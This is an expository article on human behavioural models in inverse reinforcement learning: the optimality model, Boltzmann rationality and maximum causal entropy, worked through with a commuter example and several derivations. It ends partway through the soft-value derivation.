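# Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy as models of human choice in inverse reinforcement learning

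## Why does learning preferences from behaviour need a model of the person?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm looks, largely by trial and error, for the behaviour that collects the highest total. Writing that score is often hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to reduce to a scoring rule. IRL instead infers the score from recordings of people doing the task. Economists have pursued much the same goal under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two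 fields independently arrived at similar mathematics.

Inferring what a person wants from a recording of their actions requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how wants lead to actions. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), most IRL algorithms use one of three models. In the optimality model, the person always takes a best available action. In the Boltzmann rationality model, the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best. In the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model, the person acts as if they valued unpredictability at each step for its own sake.

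### A commuter's choices as a decision process

Suppose a commuter drives to the same office every morning, and someone wants to learn what she cares about from her car's location log. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of similarly fitted route preferences to 110 million trips from Google Maps. The commuter is called the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour is the algorithm's input. The standard description of her situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has the following parts.

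A state *s* is her situation at one moment, such as being at home, or at the motorway interchange in heavy traffic. An action *a* is something she can do there, such as turning onto the motorway. The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) represents what she wants by giving each step a number, such as minus one for every minute on the road or a positive number for a view of the river. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is one run through the process, here one morning's drive.

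Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. The value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that someone who follows policy π can expect from state *s* onwards, and V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)], where V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a).

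Suppose the river road takes 30 minutes and the motorway takes 10 minutes to the interchange. On 80% of mornings traffic flows there, and the rest of the trip takes another 10 minutes. On the other 20% the interchange is jammed, and the commuter can either queue for 40 minutes or take side streets for 30. If she cares only about time, and γ is 1 because the trip is short, then Q*(home, motorway) = −10 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −24, while Q*(home, river road) = −30. The jam counts as −30 rather than −40 because Q* is calculated assuming that she makes the best choice at the interchange. If the river view is also worth ten minutes of driving to her, the value of the river road rises to −20 and it becomes her best route.

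### Running the problem backwards

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem of finding an MDP's reward function from the rest of the MDP and observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms require the demonstrator's complete policy, but the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which is all that a location log provides.

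Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the task as a question of probability, and their version shows most plainly where the person comes in. Write D for the log, a list of states and the actions taken in them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate reward in light of the log:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The prior P(R) holds whatever the observer believed beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest, for instance, a prior concentrated near zero for problems in which most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the scale for problems with a few clear goals. The other factor, P(D | R), is the probability that a person with reward R would have behaved as the log records. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout, so this factor splits into one term per step:

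P(D | R) ∝ π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × … × π_R(a_k | s_k),

where π_R is the policy that someone with reward R would follow. (The transition probabilities also affect which states turn up, but they are the same under every candidate reward and cancel.) The rule that leads from R to π_R is the behavioural model. A perfect road map does not contain it, and neither does the prior over rewards. It is a claim about the person, and everything that the log can teach about her wants passes through it.

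### What goes wrong if people always choose the best

The optimality model is the natural starting point because it needs no extra parameters and matches the ordinary idea that people act to get results they want. It sets π_R to zero for every action whose Q* value is below the maximum. In a log of twenty mornings, the commuter takes the motorway on nineteen and the river road on one. Under the time-only reward, the river road is six minutes worse, so the one river morning has probability zero, and so does the whole log, because the probabilities of the mornings are multiplied together. Under the reward that values the view at ten minutes, the nineteen motorway mornings have probability zero, so Bayes' rule rules out both rewards.

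The only rewards consistent with the log are those that make the two routes equally good for her, which happens when the view is worth exactly six minutes. If she breaks such ties by tossing a coin, every log of twenty mornings has the same probability, about one in a million, whether it shows nineteen motorway trips or one. Her strong tendency to take the motorway, which any human onlooker would see as the main fact about her, then has no effect on the inferred reward.

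This does not depend on the invented numbers. Rawat and Rust note that in an MDP a single action is generally best in each state, so behaviour that mixes actions cannot in general be optimal, yet most policies that researchers estimate from data are mixed. Dynamic discrete choice models explain this by assuming that the person sees things the observer does not. Perhaps the radio reported an accident that morning, and the river road really was best. The person's choices can then be optimal and seem random only because the observer lacks information. In other cases the person has not yet learned to choose optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who samples film genres for a while before finding out that thrillers are their favourite. A method that treats the early choices as optimal will infer the wrong preferences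 from them.

The optimality model also has the opposite problem of ruling out too few rewards. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy gets a total reward of zero and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward fits any possible log of behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes this in calling the problem ill-posed. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a central difficulty and proposed using a linear program to find rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

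A preference among rewards can settle ties of this kind. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a particular prior, which favours rewards near zero. The margin rule therefore amounts to a prior belief about what people want. No such belief helps with the slip, because the slip has zero likelihood under any reward and multiplying by a prior still gives zero, so a different behavioural model is needed.

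Even a crude model that allows mistakes works, such as one in which the commuter takes her best route on 95% of mornings and the other route on the remaining 5%. Nineteen motorway trips and one river trip are now possible under both candidate rewards, and they are about 10²³ times more probable under the time-only reward than under the reward with the view. The river morning counts slightly against the time-only reward but no longer rules it out. Boltzmann rationality and the MCE model both refine this idea by making a mistake less likely the more reward it loses, and both give every action some probability. Gleave and Toyer give that as an important reason for using the MCE model with people, who "frequently deviate from optimality in complex tasks". Any set of demonstrations is possible under the model, including sets that only a trivial reward would make optimal.

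Ramachandran and Amir, who use a Boltzmann likelihood, tested their Bayesian method against Ng and Russell's on simulated demonstrators that were slightly suboptimal. One kind learned by trial and error, with a learning rate set so that it came close to the best policy without reaching it; the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones and policies with lower loss. The result is encouraging but hard to attribute to the behavioural model alone, since the two methods also differ in how they choose among the rewards that fit. The demonstrators were also programs, and the experimenters had chosen their shortcomings and kept them small.

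### Copying the commuter and understanding her

How much this matters depends on why the observer wants to learn the reward. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish apprenticeship learning, where the goal is to act as well as the demonstrator, from reward learning, where the reward itself is of interest. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction between imitating an agent and learning its preferences.

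Imitation does not strictly need a reward. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) present IRL alongside behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. However, a learned reward transfers better to new environments. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue that a slight change in the environment will probably make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and yields a new policy. For example, if a bridge on a commuter's usual route closes, a model that has learned her dislike of delay can still work out a new route.

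However, a learner that only needs to imitate someone in an unchanged environment can do well even if the reward it infers is quite wrong. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the commuter might be minutes on the road and minutes beside the river. Expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals. A learner that spends as long on the road and as long beside the river as she does, on average, therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

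Someone who wants to know her preferences has no such protection. Suppose now that the view of the river is worth ten minutes to the commuter, but she believes that the river road takes 40 minutes because of roadworks that ended last year. She scores the river road at −30 and the motorway at −24, so she takes the motorway, apart from the odd slip. A car that copies her gets her to work as well as she gets herself there. But an observer who uses the 95% rule and assumes that she knows the roads concludes with great confidence that she does not care about the view. More data makes this worse, since each further motorway morning multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by 19. If the behavioural model had included her mistaken belief, both candidate rewards would have predicted the motorway equally well, and the observer would rightly have concluded nothing about the view from the log.

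The two aims are harder to separate than this suggests, because the main reason to imitate through a reward is to use that reward in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards that fit the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting. If the commuter moves to a city with a fast, dull road and a slower, scenic one, an assistant that has learned the time-only reward will send her down the dull one. Nothing in the old city would have exposed the error, because the assistant's routes matched hers and the log held no separate record of what she enjoyed.

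## What does Boltzmann rationality say, and why was it adopted?

Boltzmann rationality makes an option's probability grow exponentially with its value. When a person picks one option c from a set C, and r(c) is that option's reward, the rule is

P(c | C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β controls how sharply choice favours better options. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a system and β is the inverse of its temperature. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit model, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

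Suppose a person chooses among three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so she picks the best option 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. At β = 5 she picks the best option 99.3% of the time and the worst about once in 22,000 choices. At β = 0 she picks each a third of the time. The odds between any two options are exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling every reward while halving β doesn't change them either, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward.

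### Options, actions and whole trajectories

In a task with many steps, the options can be the actions available at each step. Their value is then Q*, which assumes optimal behaviour afterwards:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)).

For the commuter who cares only about time, Q* is −24 for the motorway and −30 for the river road. A β of 0.49 per minute makes the odds exp(0.49 × 6), or about 19 to 1, matching the crude rule that she takes her best route on 95% of mornings. But the crude rule gives every mistake the same 5% probability. With β = 0.49, when one of two routes is a minute slower, she takes it 38% of the time. At a jammed interchange, where the queue takes ten minutes longer than the side streets, she joins the queue less than 1% of the time.

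In this version, the person can err now, yet oddly she values each action as if she will never err again. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent alternative in which the values account for her future errors. A commuter with β = 0.1 would join the queue in 27% of jams, and accounting for that lowers the value of the motorway from −24 to about −24.5. The adjustment is small here but can add up over a long task. The self-consistent policy isn't always unique, although Cundy and Filan report no trouble from this in practice.

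The options can also be whole trajectories:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β × total reward of ξ).

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration this way, as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced. The action and trajectory versions can give different predictions for the same map. Suppose a left turn out of the commuter's street leads to one 30-minute route and a right turn leads to two separate 30-minute routes. The turns have equal Q*, so the action version predicts that she turns right half the time. The trajectory version gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so it predicts that she turns right two-thirds of the time. A clear run on the motorway also has a higher total reward than a jammed one, and the trajectory version treats the clear run as something she can choose, even though it depends on luck. The maximum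 causal entropy model corrects this.

### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the ratio form of the rule from a requirement on odds. As Rodríguez puts it in his lecture notes, the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on the choice set. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any two sets A and B that both contain x and y,

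P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B).

If the commuter takes the motorway 19 times for every trip on the river road, then under Boltzmann rationality a new tunnel may draw traffic from both, but the ratio between them must stay 19 to 1.

The derivation in the course notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) uses one option z as a benchmark. Give every option x a weight w(x) equal to the odds of choosing x over z. By IIA those odds are the same in every set, so the odds of x over y must be w(x)/w(y). The probabilities within a set add up to one, which leaves only

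P(x | C) = w(x) / Σ_y w(y).

Any positive weight w(x) can be written as exp(v(x)), so writing it that way makes the rule look like the Boltzmann rule but doesn't connect v to reward. Someone who chose in proportion to the square of the reward would satisfy IIA too. Breitmoser (2021), in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, shows that when every option has positive probability, the form that economists use requires four assumptions. One is IIA, and another is translation invariance, which means roughly that adding the same amount to every option's reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Translation invariance makes the rule exponential. If the odds of choosing a reward of 2 over a reward of 1 must equal the odds of choosing 1 over 0, then each extra unit of reward multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(β).

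Luce's axiom describes only behaviour. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever other options are available, and this could hold for a person who deliberates badly or for one whose tastes fluctuate.

### Noise added to each value

McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) gave economists a different foundation, random utility. Each option i has a value v_i plus a random noise term ε_i, and the person picks the option with the largest total. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* assumes that the noise terms are independent across options and people and all come from the same extreme value distribution. This distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, is a lopsided bell curve with density exp(−x − e^(−x)), and a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

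To find the probability that option i wins, first hold its noise at ε_i = x. Option i beats option j if ε_j is less than x + v_i − v_j, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) × e^(v_j − v_i)). The noise terms are independent, so the probability of beating all the others is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Averaging over x with the Gumbel density then gives

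P(i) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) S) dx, where S = Σ_j e^(v_j − v_i).

The sum S includes j = i, which contributes 1 and comes from the density of ε_i itself. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−tS) dt = 1/S = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j).

Making the noise σ times as large has the same effect on choices as dividing every v by σ, so β = 1/σ. The commuter's β of 0.49 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 minutes on each route.

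Conversely, Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, cite proofs by McFadden and Yellott that a random utility model yields this formula only if the noise follows the extreme value distribution. They add that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to have that distribution. The assumption that the noise is independent across options can also fail. For example, if two routes share a stretch of motorway, an accident there delays both.

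Random utility models don't specify whether the noise comes from the person's errors or from what the observer can't see. The person may misjudge each option a little, in which case a low-value choice is a mistake. Or she may know every ε while the observer doesn't, as Rawat and Rust assume for dynamic discrete choice. The integral over ε is the same in both cases.

### Knowing only the average

Jeon and colleagues give a derivation that starts from what an observer knows. The derivation uses entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(c) log P(c), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. By the principle of maximum entropy, an observer who knows a few facts about a distribution should adopt the most spread-out distribution that fits them, because any other would include information the observer lacks.

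The fact that Jeon and colleagues assume is that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount, which they write as ε (no relation to the noise terms above). If the average is m, the task is to maximise H(P) subject to Σ P(c) r(c) = m and Σ P(c) = 1. Setting the derivative for each P(c) to zero gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0,

where β and μ are the multipliers that enforce the two constraints. Hence P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c)), with β determined by the shortfall. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.007 gives β = 5. Other distributions have the same average as the one at β = 1. A person could pick the best option 79% of the time, the worst 21% and the middle one never. But that distribution has an entropy of only 0.52, against 0.83 for the Boltzmann rule, and an observer who adopted it would be claiming to know that the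 person avoids the middle option.

Jeon and colleagues describe this as a model of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough, but it fits that idea only loosely. Suppose someone meets the three options in random order and accepts the first one worth at least 1. She picks each of the top two half the time and never picks the worst, so her average is 1.5. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average gives the options probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, from best to worst. This doesn't match how often she picks each option, because the derivation uses no information about how she decides.

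The derivation also relies on a known average reward to determine β. In IRL the observer doesn't know the rewards, so can't know the average reward either, and has to assume a value for β.

### When thinking is costly

A further group of derivations does describe how a person decides. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, suppose that she starts with default choice probabilities p₀ and that moving away from them takes effort. They require the cost of making an event certain to depend only on its probability, to be higher for less likely events, and to add up when the change happens in stages. Only a logarithm meets all these conditions, so the cost is −(1/β) log p. The person then maximises expected utility minus the cost of the change:

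Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

The solution is p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(β U(x)), and a uniform default gives the plain Boltzmann rule.

Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the default is uniform and β = 1. Someone who always picks the best option gets a reward of 2 but uses 1.10 in effort, for a net of 0.90. Someone who doesn't think at all gets 1 on average and uses no effort. The Boltzmann chooser gets 1.58 on average and uses 0.27 in effort, for a net of 1.31, the highest possible. On this account her mistakes are worth making, since avoiding them would add more effort than reward.

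Ortega and Braun acknowledge that solving the constrained problem explicitly would be harder than solving the unconstrained one she was trying to avoid. They answer that she can instead draw options at random, keep the best so far and stop when her resources run out, and they prove a theorem that links β to the number of draws. The theorem guarantees a close match only when the number of draws is large, and by then both procedures almost always pick the best option. With only three draws from the three options, with replacement, she would end up with the best one 70% of the time, the middle one 26% and the worst 4%, which is not far from the Boltzmann figures at β = 1. But these percentages would stay the same if the best option were worth 100, because keeping the best draw depends only on the order of the options, whereas the Boltzmann probabilities also depend on their values.

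The default p₀ matters more for IRL. Suppose habit gives the three options default probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. At β = 1, the person now picks them 56%, 21% and 23% of the time, so she picks the worst option more often than the middle one. An observer who applies the plain rule with the correct β and sets the middle option's reward to 1 will mistake her habit for a preference and infer a reward of 1.1 for the worst option, when its true reward is 0.

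Matějka and McKay reach a similar formula from costly information. Their decision maker is unsure what each option will pay and can investigate before choosing. Investigation costs λ for each unit of entropy that it removes from her beliefs, roughly as if she paid for every yes-or-no question, and she is free to decide what to ask. Her best strategy, when the actual payoffs are v, leads her to choose option i with probability

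P_i(v) = p_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j exp(v_j/λ).

Here p_i is her probability of choosing option i before she investigates, which depends on her prior beliefs and on λ. The plain rule, with β = 1/λ, is the special case in which all the options look the same to her before she investigates. That might describe a newcomer choosing between two unfamiliar roads. It fits badly with a commuter who has driven both for years, and IRL typically uses data like the commuter's driving log.

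The prior probabilities also change how the model treats duplicate options. In 1960 Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom gives implausible results for such options. If a second, identical bus is added to a choice between a train and a bus, for example, the formula predicts that some train passengers will switch to the buses. Matějka and McKay show that a decision maker who knows that the buses are equivalent ignores one of them. The plain Boltzmann rule satisfies IIA exactly, which is what Debreu objected to, although Cundy and Filan cite him in saying that the rule violates IIA.

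How far this supports the exponential form depends on how one measures information. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results rest heavily on the entropy-based cost. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020), Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues generalise the result and find that, for a given prior, suitable information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. So a person who allocates attention optimally need not follow the Boltzmann rule.

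### What kind of claim the rule makes

The idea that thinking takes effort is therefore a theory of how the person's mind works, while maximum entropy is a method for an observer with incomplete information. Ortega and Braun show that maximising entropy for a fixed expected utility leads to the same distribution as maximising expected utility for a fixed entropy. They call the first a principle for estimation and the second a principle for bounded decision-making. Random utility can describe either the person's mind or the observer's ignorance, depending on whether the noise comes from the person's judgement or from facts that the observer can't see.

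We can't tell from the log which explanation is right, because all of them can assign the same probability to the commuter's one morning on the river road. So even a model that predicts her choices well doesn't show that the low-value ones were mistakes. The difference matters when an assistant uses her learned reward to advise her. If she was inattentive that morning, a prompt to take the motorway would have saved her six minutes. If she had heard on the radio about an accident on the motorway, the same prompt would have sent her towards it.

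### How the rule entered inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir brought the rule into IRL in 2007 by using it for each step's term in their Bayesian likelihood:

P(D | R) ∝ Π_t exp(β Q*(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s_t, b)),

where Q* is the optimal value under the candidate reward R. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used the same kind of rule to model how people work out someone's goal by watching them move. Their subjects were the onlookers. Success there suggests that people expect each other to be roughly Boltzmann-rational, which is weaker than evidence that they are. By 2018 Cundy and Filan could describe the rule as a common model of human planning, and they cited Ortega and Braun for its theoretical justification. That justification had appeared five years after Ramachandran and Amir's paper.

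Each derivation concerns a single choice among options with known values. Getting exp(βQ*) in a task with many steps requires using Q* for those values, which adds the assumption that the person expects to act optimally from then on. When Ortega and Braun carry information costs through a sequence of decisions, the value of a later state becomes a log-sum-exp over the choices there, instead of the maximum used in Q*. Rawat and Rust get the same kind of expression from Gumbel noise that recurs at every step. Matějka and McKay's paper gives no sequential version of their model, and Rawat and Rust point out that such a version would have to include the person's changing beliefs in the state.

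Boltzmann rationality is also useful in practice because it gives every action positive probability, so no single slip can rule out the true reward. It also allows choices to count as evidence against the reward that is zero everywhere, which the optimality model could not exclude. Because the commuter strongly favours the motorway, her log of nineteen motorway trips and one river trip is about 20,000 times more probable under the time-only reward with β = 0.49 than under the zero reward.

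The likelihood is also smooth enough for standard optimisation. Raising the chosen option's reward increases the log-probability of the choice at a rate of β(1 − P), where P is the probability of that option. Raising another option's reward lowers it at a rate of β times that other option's probability. These rates give the direction in which to adjust the rewards, and they are largest when the current reward estimate made the observed choice improbable. In a multi-step task, the likelihood is smooth in the values Q* but not everywhere in the rewards, because Q* contains a maximum and so has kinks where the best plan changes.

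The third attraction is that the model has only one free parameter, β. However, an observer can infer how much the commuter values the view from her 19 to 1 odds only once β is fixed. With β = 0.49 per minute, the log fits best if the view is worth nothing to her. With β = 1, it fits best if the view is worth about three minutes of driving, and with β = 0.25, if her dislike of the river road is equivalent to nearly six minutes of driving. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the observer needs other evidence about how consistent she is, or about how she trades time against other things.

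### Comparisons, corrections and stop buttons

When there are only two options, the rule becomes

P(1 over 2) = exp(β r₁) / (exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. Luce extended it to larger sets in 1959. At β = 1, someone comparing options with rewards of 2 and 1 prefers the better one 73% of the time. In reward learning, the two options are often recordings of behaviour. The commuter might watch two simulated drives and say which she would rather take.

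Jeon and colleagues extended the idea to many other kinds of feedback under the name reward-rational choice. Their model uses a set C of options that the person chose from, whether or not anyone presented them to her, and a grounding function ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. The probability of choosing c is then proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of ψ(c)).

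Switching a robot off shows why the grounding is necessary. The person can either press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the robot completing its trajectory, and pressing the button corresponds to the robot following that trajectory up to that moment and then standing still. If standing still is worth −1 and the rest of the robot's plan is worth −5, a person with β = 1 presses the button 98% of the time, so a press is strong evidence that the plan was bad. An instruction in words corresponds to a trajectory picked at random from those that satisfy it. Even the state of a room can count as a choice, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that someone put effort into lining them up.

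A shared formula lets a learner combine these sources and compare how informative they are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections. As β approaches infinity, each piece of feedback becomes one or more hard constraints. A comparison, for example, requires the chosen trajectory to be at least as good as the rejected one. With five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible rewards the most in the paper's test environment, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it the most. Both rankings rest on the assumption that people give each kind of feedback the way the model describes.

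The method's weak point is the set of options when that set is not stated explicitly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may get an implicit set wrong and so infer a worse reward. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because she considers only taxis and walking, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been faster. An observer who includes the bicycle among her options will wrongly conclude that she likes riding in taxis.

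## What is the maximum causal entropy model, and how is a reward fitted with it?

The maximum-entropy derivation of Boltzmann rationality needs the person's average reward, which an observer in IRL can't know. The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model instead uses averages that the observer can measure, such as the minutes the commuter spends on the road. It also separates luck from choice, so it doesn't treat light traffic on the motorway as something she chose.

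### Many policies have the same averages

The model builds on feature matching, Abbeel and Ng's approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the learner copies the demonstrator's average feature totals, such as her minutes beside the river. Write φ(s, a) for the list of features of taking action *a* in state *s*, so that the reward is θ·φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ. The discounted feature totals that a policy collects on average are its feature expectations:

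μ(π) = E_π[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t, a_t)].

The policy's expected total reward is then θ·μ(π). If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 and the two lists of averages are within a distance ε of each other, the expected total rewards differ by at most ε.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a match by building up a list of policies. Each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. When the margin falls below ε, some mixture of the listed policies has averages within ε of hers. To follow the mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each trajectory and keeps to it. The weights serve only to find the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

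Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching does not single out one policy, because many policies can share the same feature averages. Suppose the commuter has three routes, which run beside the river for 0, 10 and 20 minutes, and she averages 10 minutes. She might always take the middle route, toss a coin between the other two, or take each route a third of the time. With only three routes, the observer could tell from the log which of these she does. In a real road network, a modest number of trips gives a fair estimate of the averages, but most of the possible routes never appear in the log, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among the policies that match the averages.

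### The least committed forecast

Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. It picks the most spread-out probability distribution that has the required averages, which here gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

The usual justification treats prediction as a game. Under log loss, a forecaster's penalty is −log P, where P is the probability they gave to what then happened. Suppose the forecaster knows only the 10-minute average and announces probabilities for the three routes. An opponent then picks the commuter's true habits from all those with that average. With equal probabilities, the average penalty is log 3, or 1.10 per morning, whatever the opponent picks. With a forecast of 25%, 50% and 25%, it is only 0.69 if the commuter always takes the middle route, but 1.39 if she tosses a coin between the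 other two. If the forecaster is certain that she will take the middle route, the penalty is infinite when she takes another.

The same holds in general. The maximum-entropy distribution has the form exp(θ·features)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Its expected penalty is log Z − θ·(average features), which is the same for all habits with the known averages. Any other forecast has a higher expected penalty when her habits follow the maximum-entropy distribution, because only the true probabilities minimise expected log loss. So no other forecast has a better worst case. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* credits this argument to Topsøe (1979) and to Grünwald and Dawid (2004).

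The guarantee covers forecasts of what she does, not how close the fitted weights are to what she wants. It also takes the list of features as given. If she chooses roads for their shade and the observer never recorded shade, the fit will spread her taste for shade over the recorded features that correlate with it.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum entropy principle to whole trajectories. When the environment is deterministic, the probability of a trajectory ξ is P(ξ) ∝ exp(θ·f_ξ), where f_ξ is the sum of the features along the trajectory and θ is the vector of reward weights. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to trajectories, with β absorbed into θ.

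### Why an action may depend only on the past

Traffic is random, and the commuter chooses her road before she knows whether the interchange is jammed. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, built this fact into the measure of entropy. They start from the causally conditioned probability of the actions A given the states S:

P(A‖S) = Π_t P(a_t | s₀, …, s_t, a₀, …, a_{t−1}).

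Each action depends on what has happened so far and on nothing later. In an MDP the current state is all that matters from the past, so each factor is just π(a_t | s_t), and the causal entropy, with discounting, is

H(A‖S) = E_π[−Σ_t γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t)].

*The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) bases the maximum causal entropy model on directed information theory, which engineers use to study communication channels with feedback.

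The conditional entropy of the actions given all the states is a more familiar measure, but it fails here because it treats the future as known. If the commuter takes the motorway on 95% of mornings, the causal entropy of that choice is 0.20 nats. Its conditional entropy is zero, because the full list of states shows whether she passed the interchange, and therefore which road she took.

Maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory has a different fault, because it favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that trajectory entropy equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. If a motorway flows on 80% of mornings and jams on 20%, its traffic adds 0.50 nats of what Osa and colleagues call "bonus entropy". If the two roads had identical features and the commuter had no further choices to make, maximising trajectory entropy would put her on the motorway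 62% of the time, just because its traffic is less predictable, whereas maximising causal entropy would put her there 50% of the time.

### From averages to a reward

The MCE model is the solution to a constrained problem. Let μ̂ be the average feature totals in the log. The observer looks for the policy that maximises H(A‖S) subject to μ(π) = μ̂. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here one number θ_i per feature, and forms the Lagrangian

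Λ(π, θ) = H(A‖S) + θ·(μ(π) − μ̂).

Both H(A‖S) and μ(π) are averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, so they combine into

Λ(π, θ) = E_π[Σ_t γᵗ (θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t))] − θ·μ̂.

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. For fixed θ, the best policy is therefore the best one for a person who receives θ·φ(s, a) at every step, plus a bonus of −log π(a | s), which is larger for less likely actions. The multipliers, introduced to penalize missing the target averages, now act as reward weights. The model therefore describes the demonstrator as if she valued unpredictability, although the derivation makes no assumptions about her mind. Gleave and Toyer call it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as a reward, because the resulting equations resemble those of ordinary planning.

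These equations come from working backwards from the last step. In a final state *s*, the policy should maximise

Σ_a π(a | s) × [θ·φ(s, a) − log π(a | s)]

with probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives π(a | s) ∝ exp(θ·φ(s, a)). The term in square brackets then has the same value for every action, namely log Σ_a exp(θ·φ(s, a)). This is the soft value of the state, V^soft(s). One step earlier, each action leads to states whose soft values are already known, so the problem has the same shape with those values added in:

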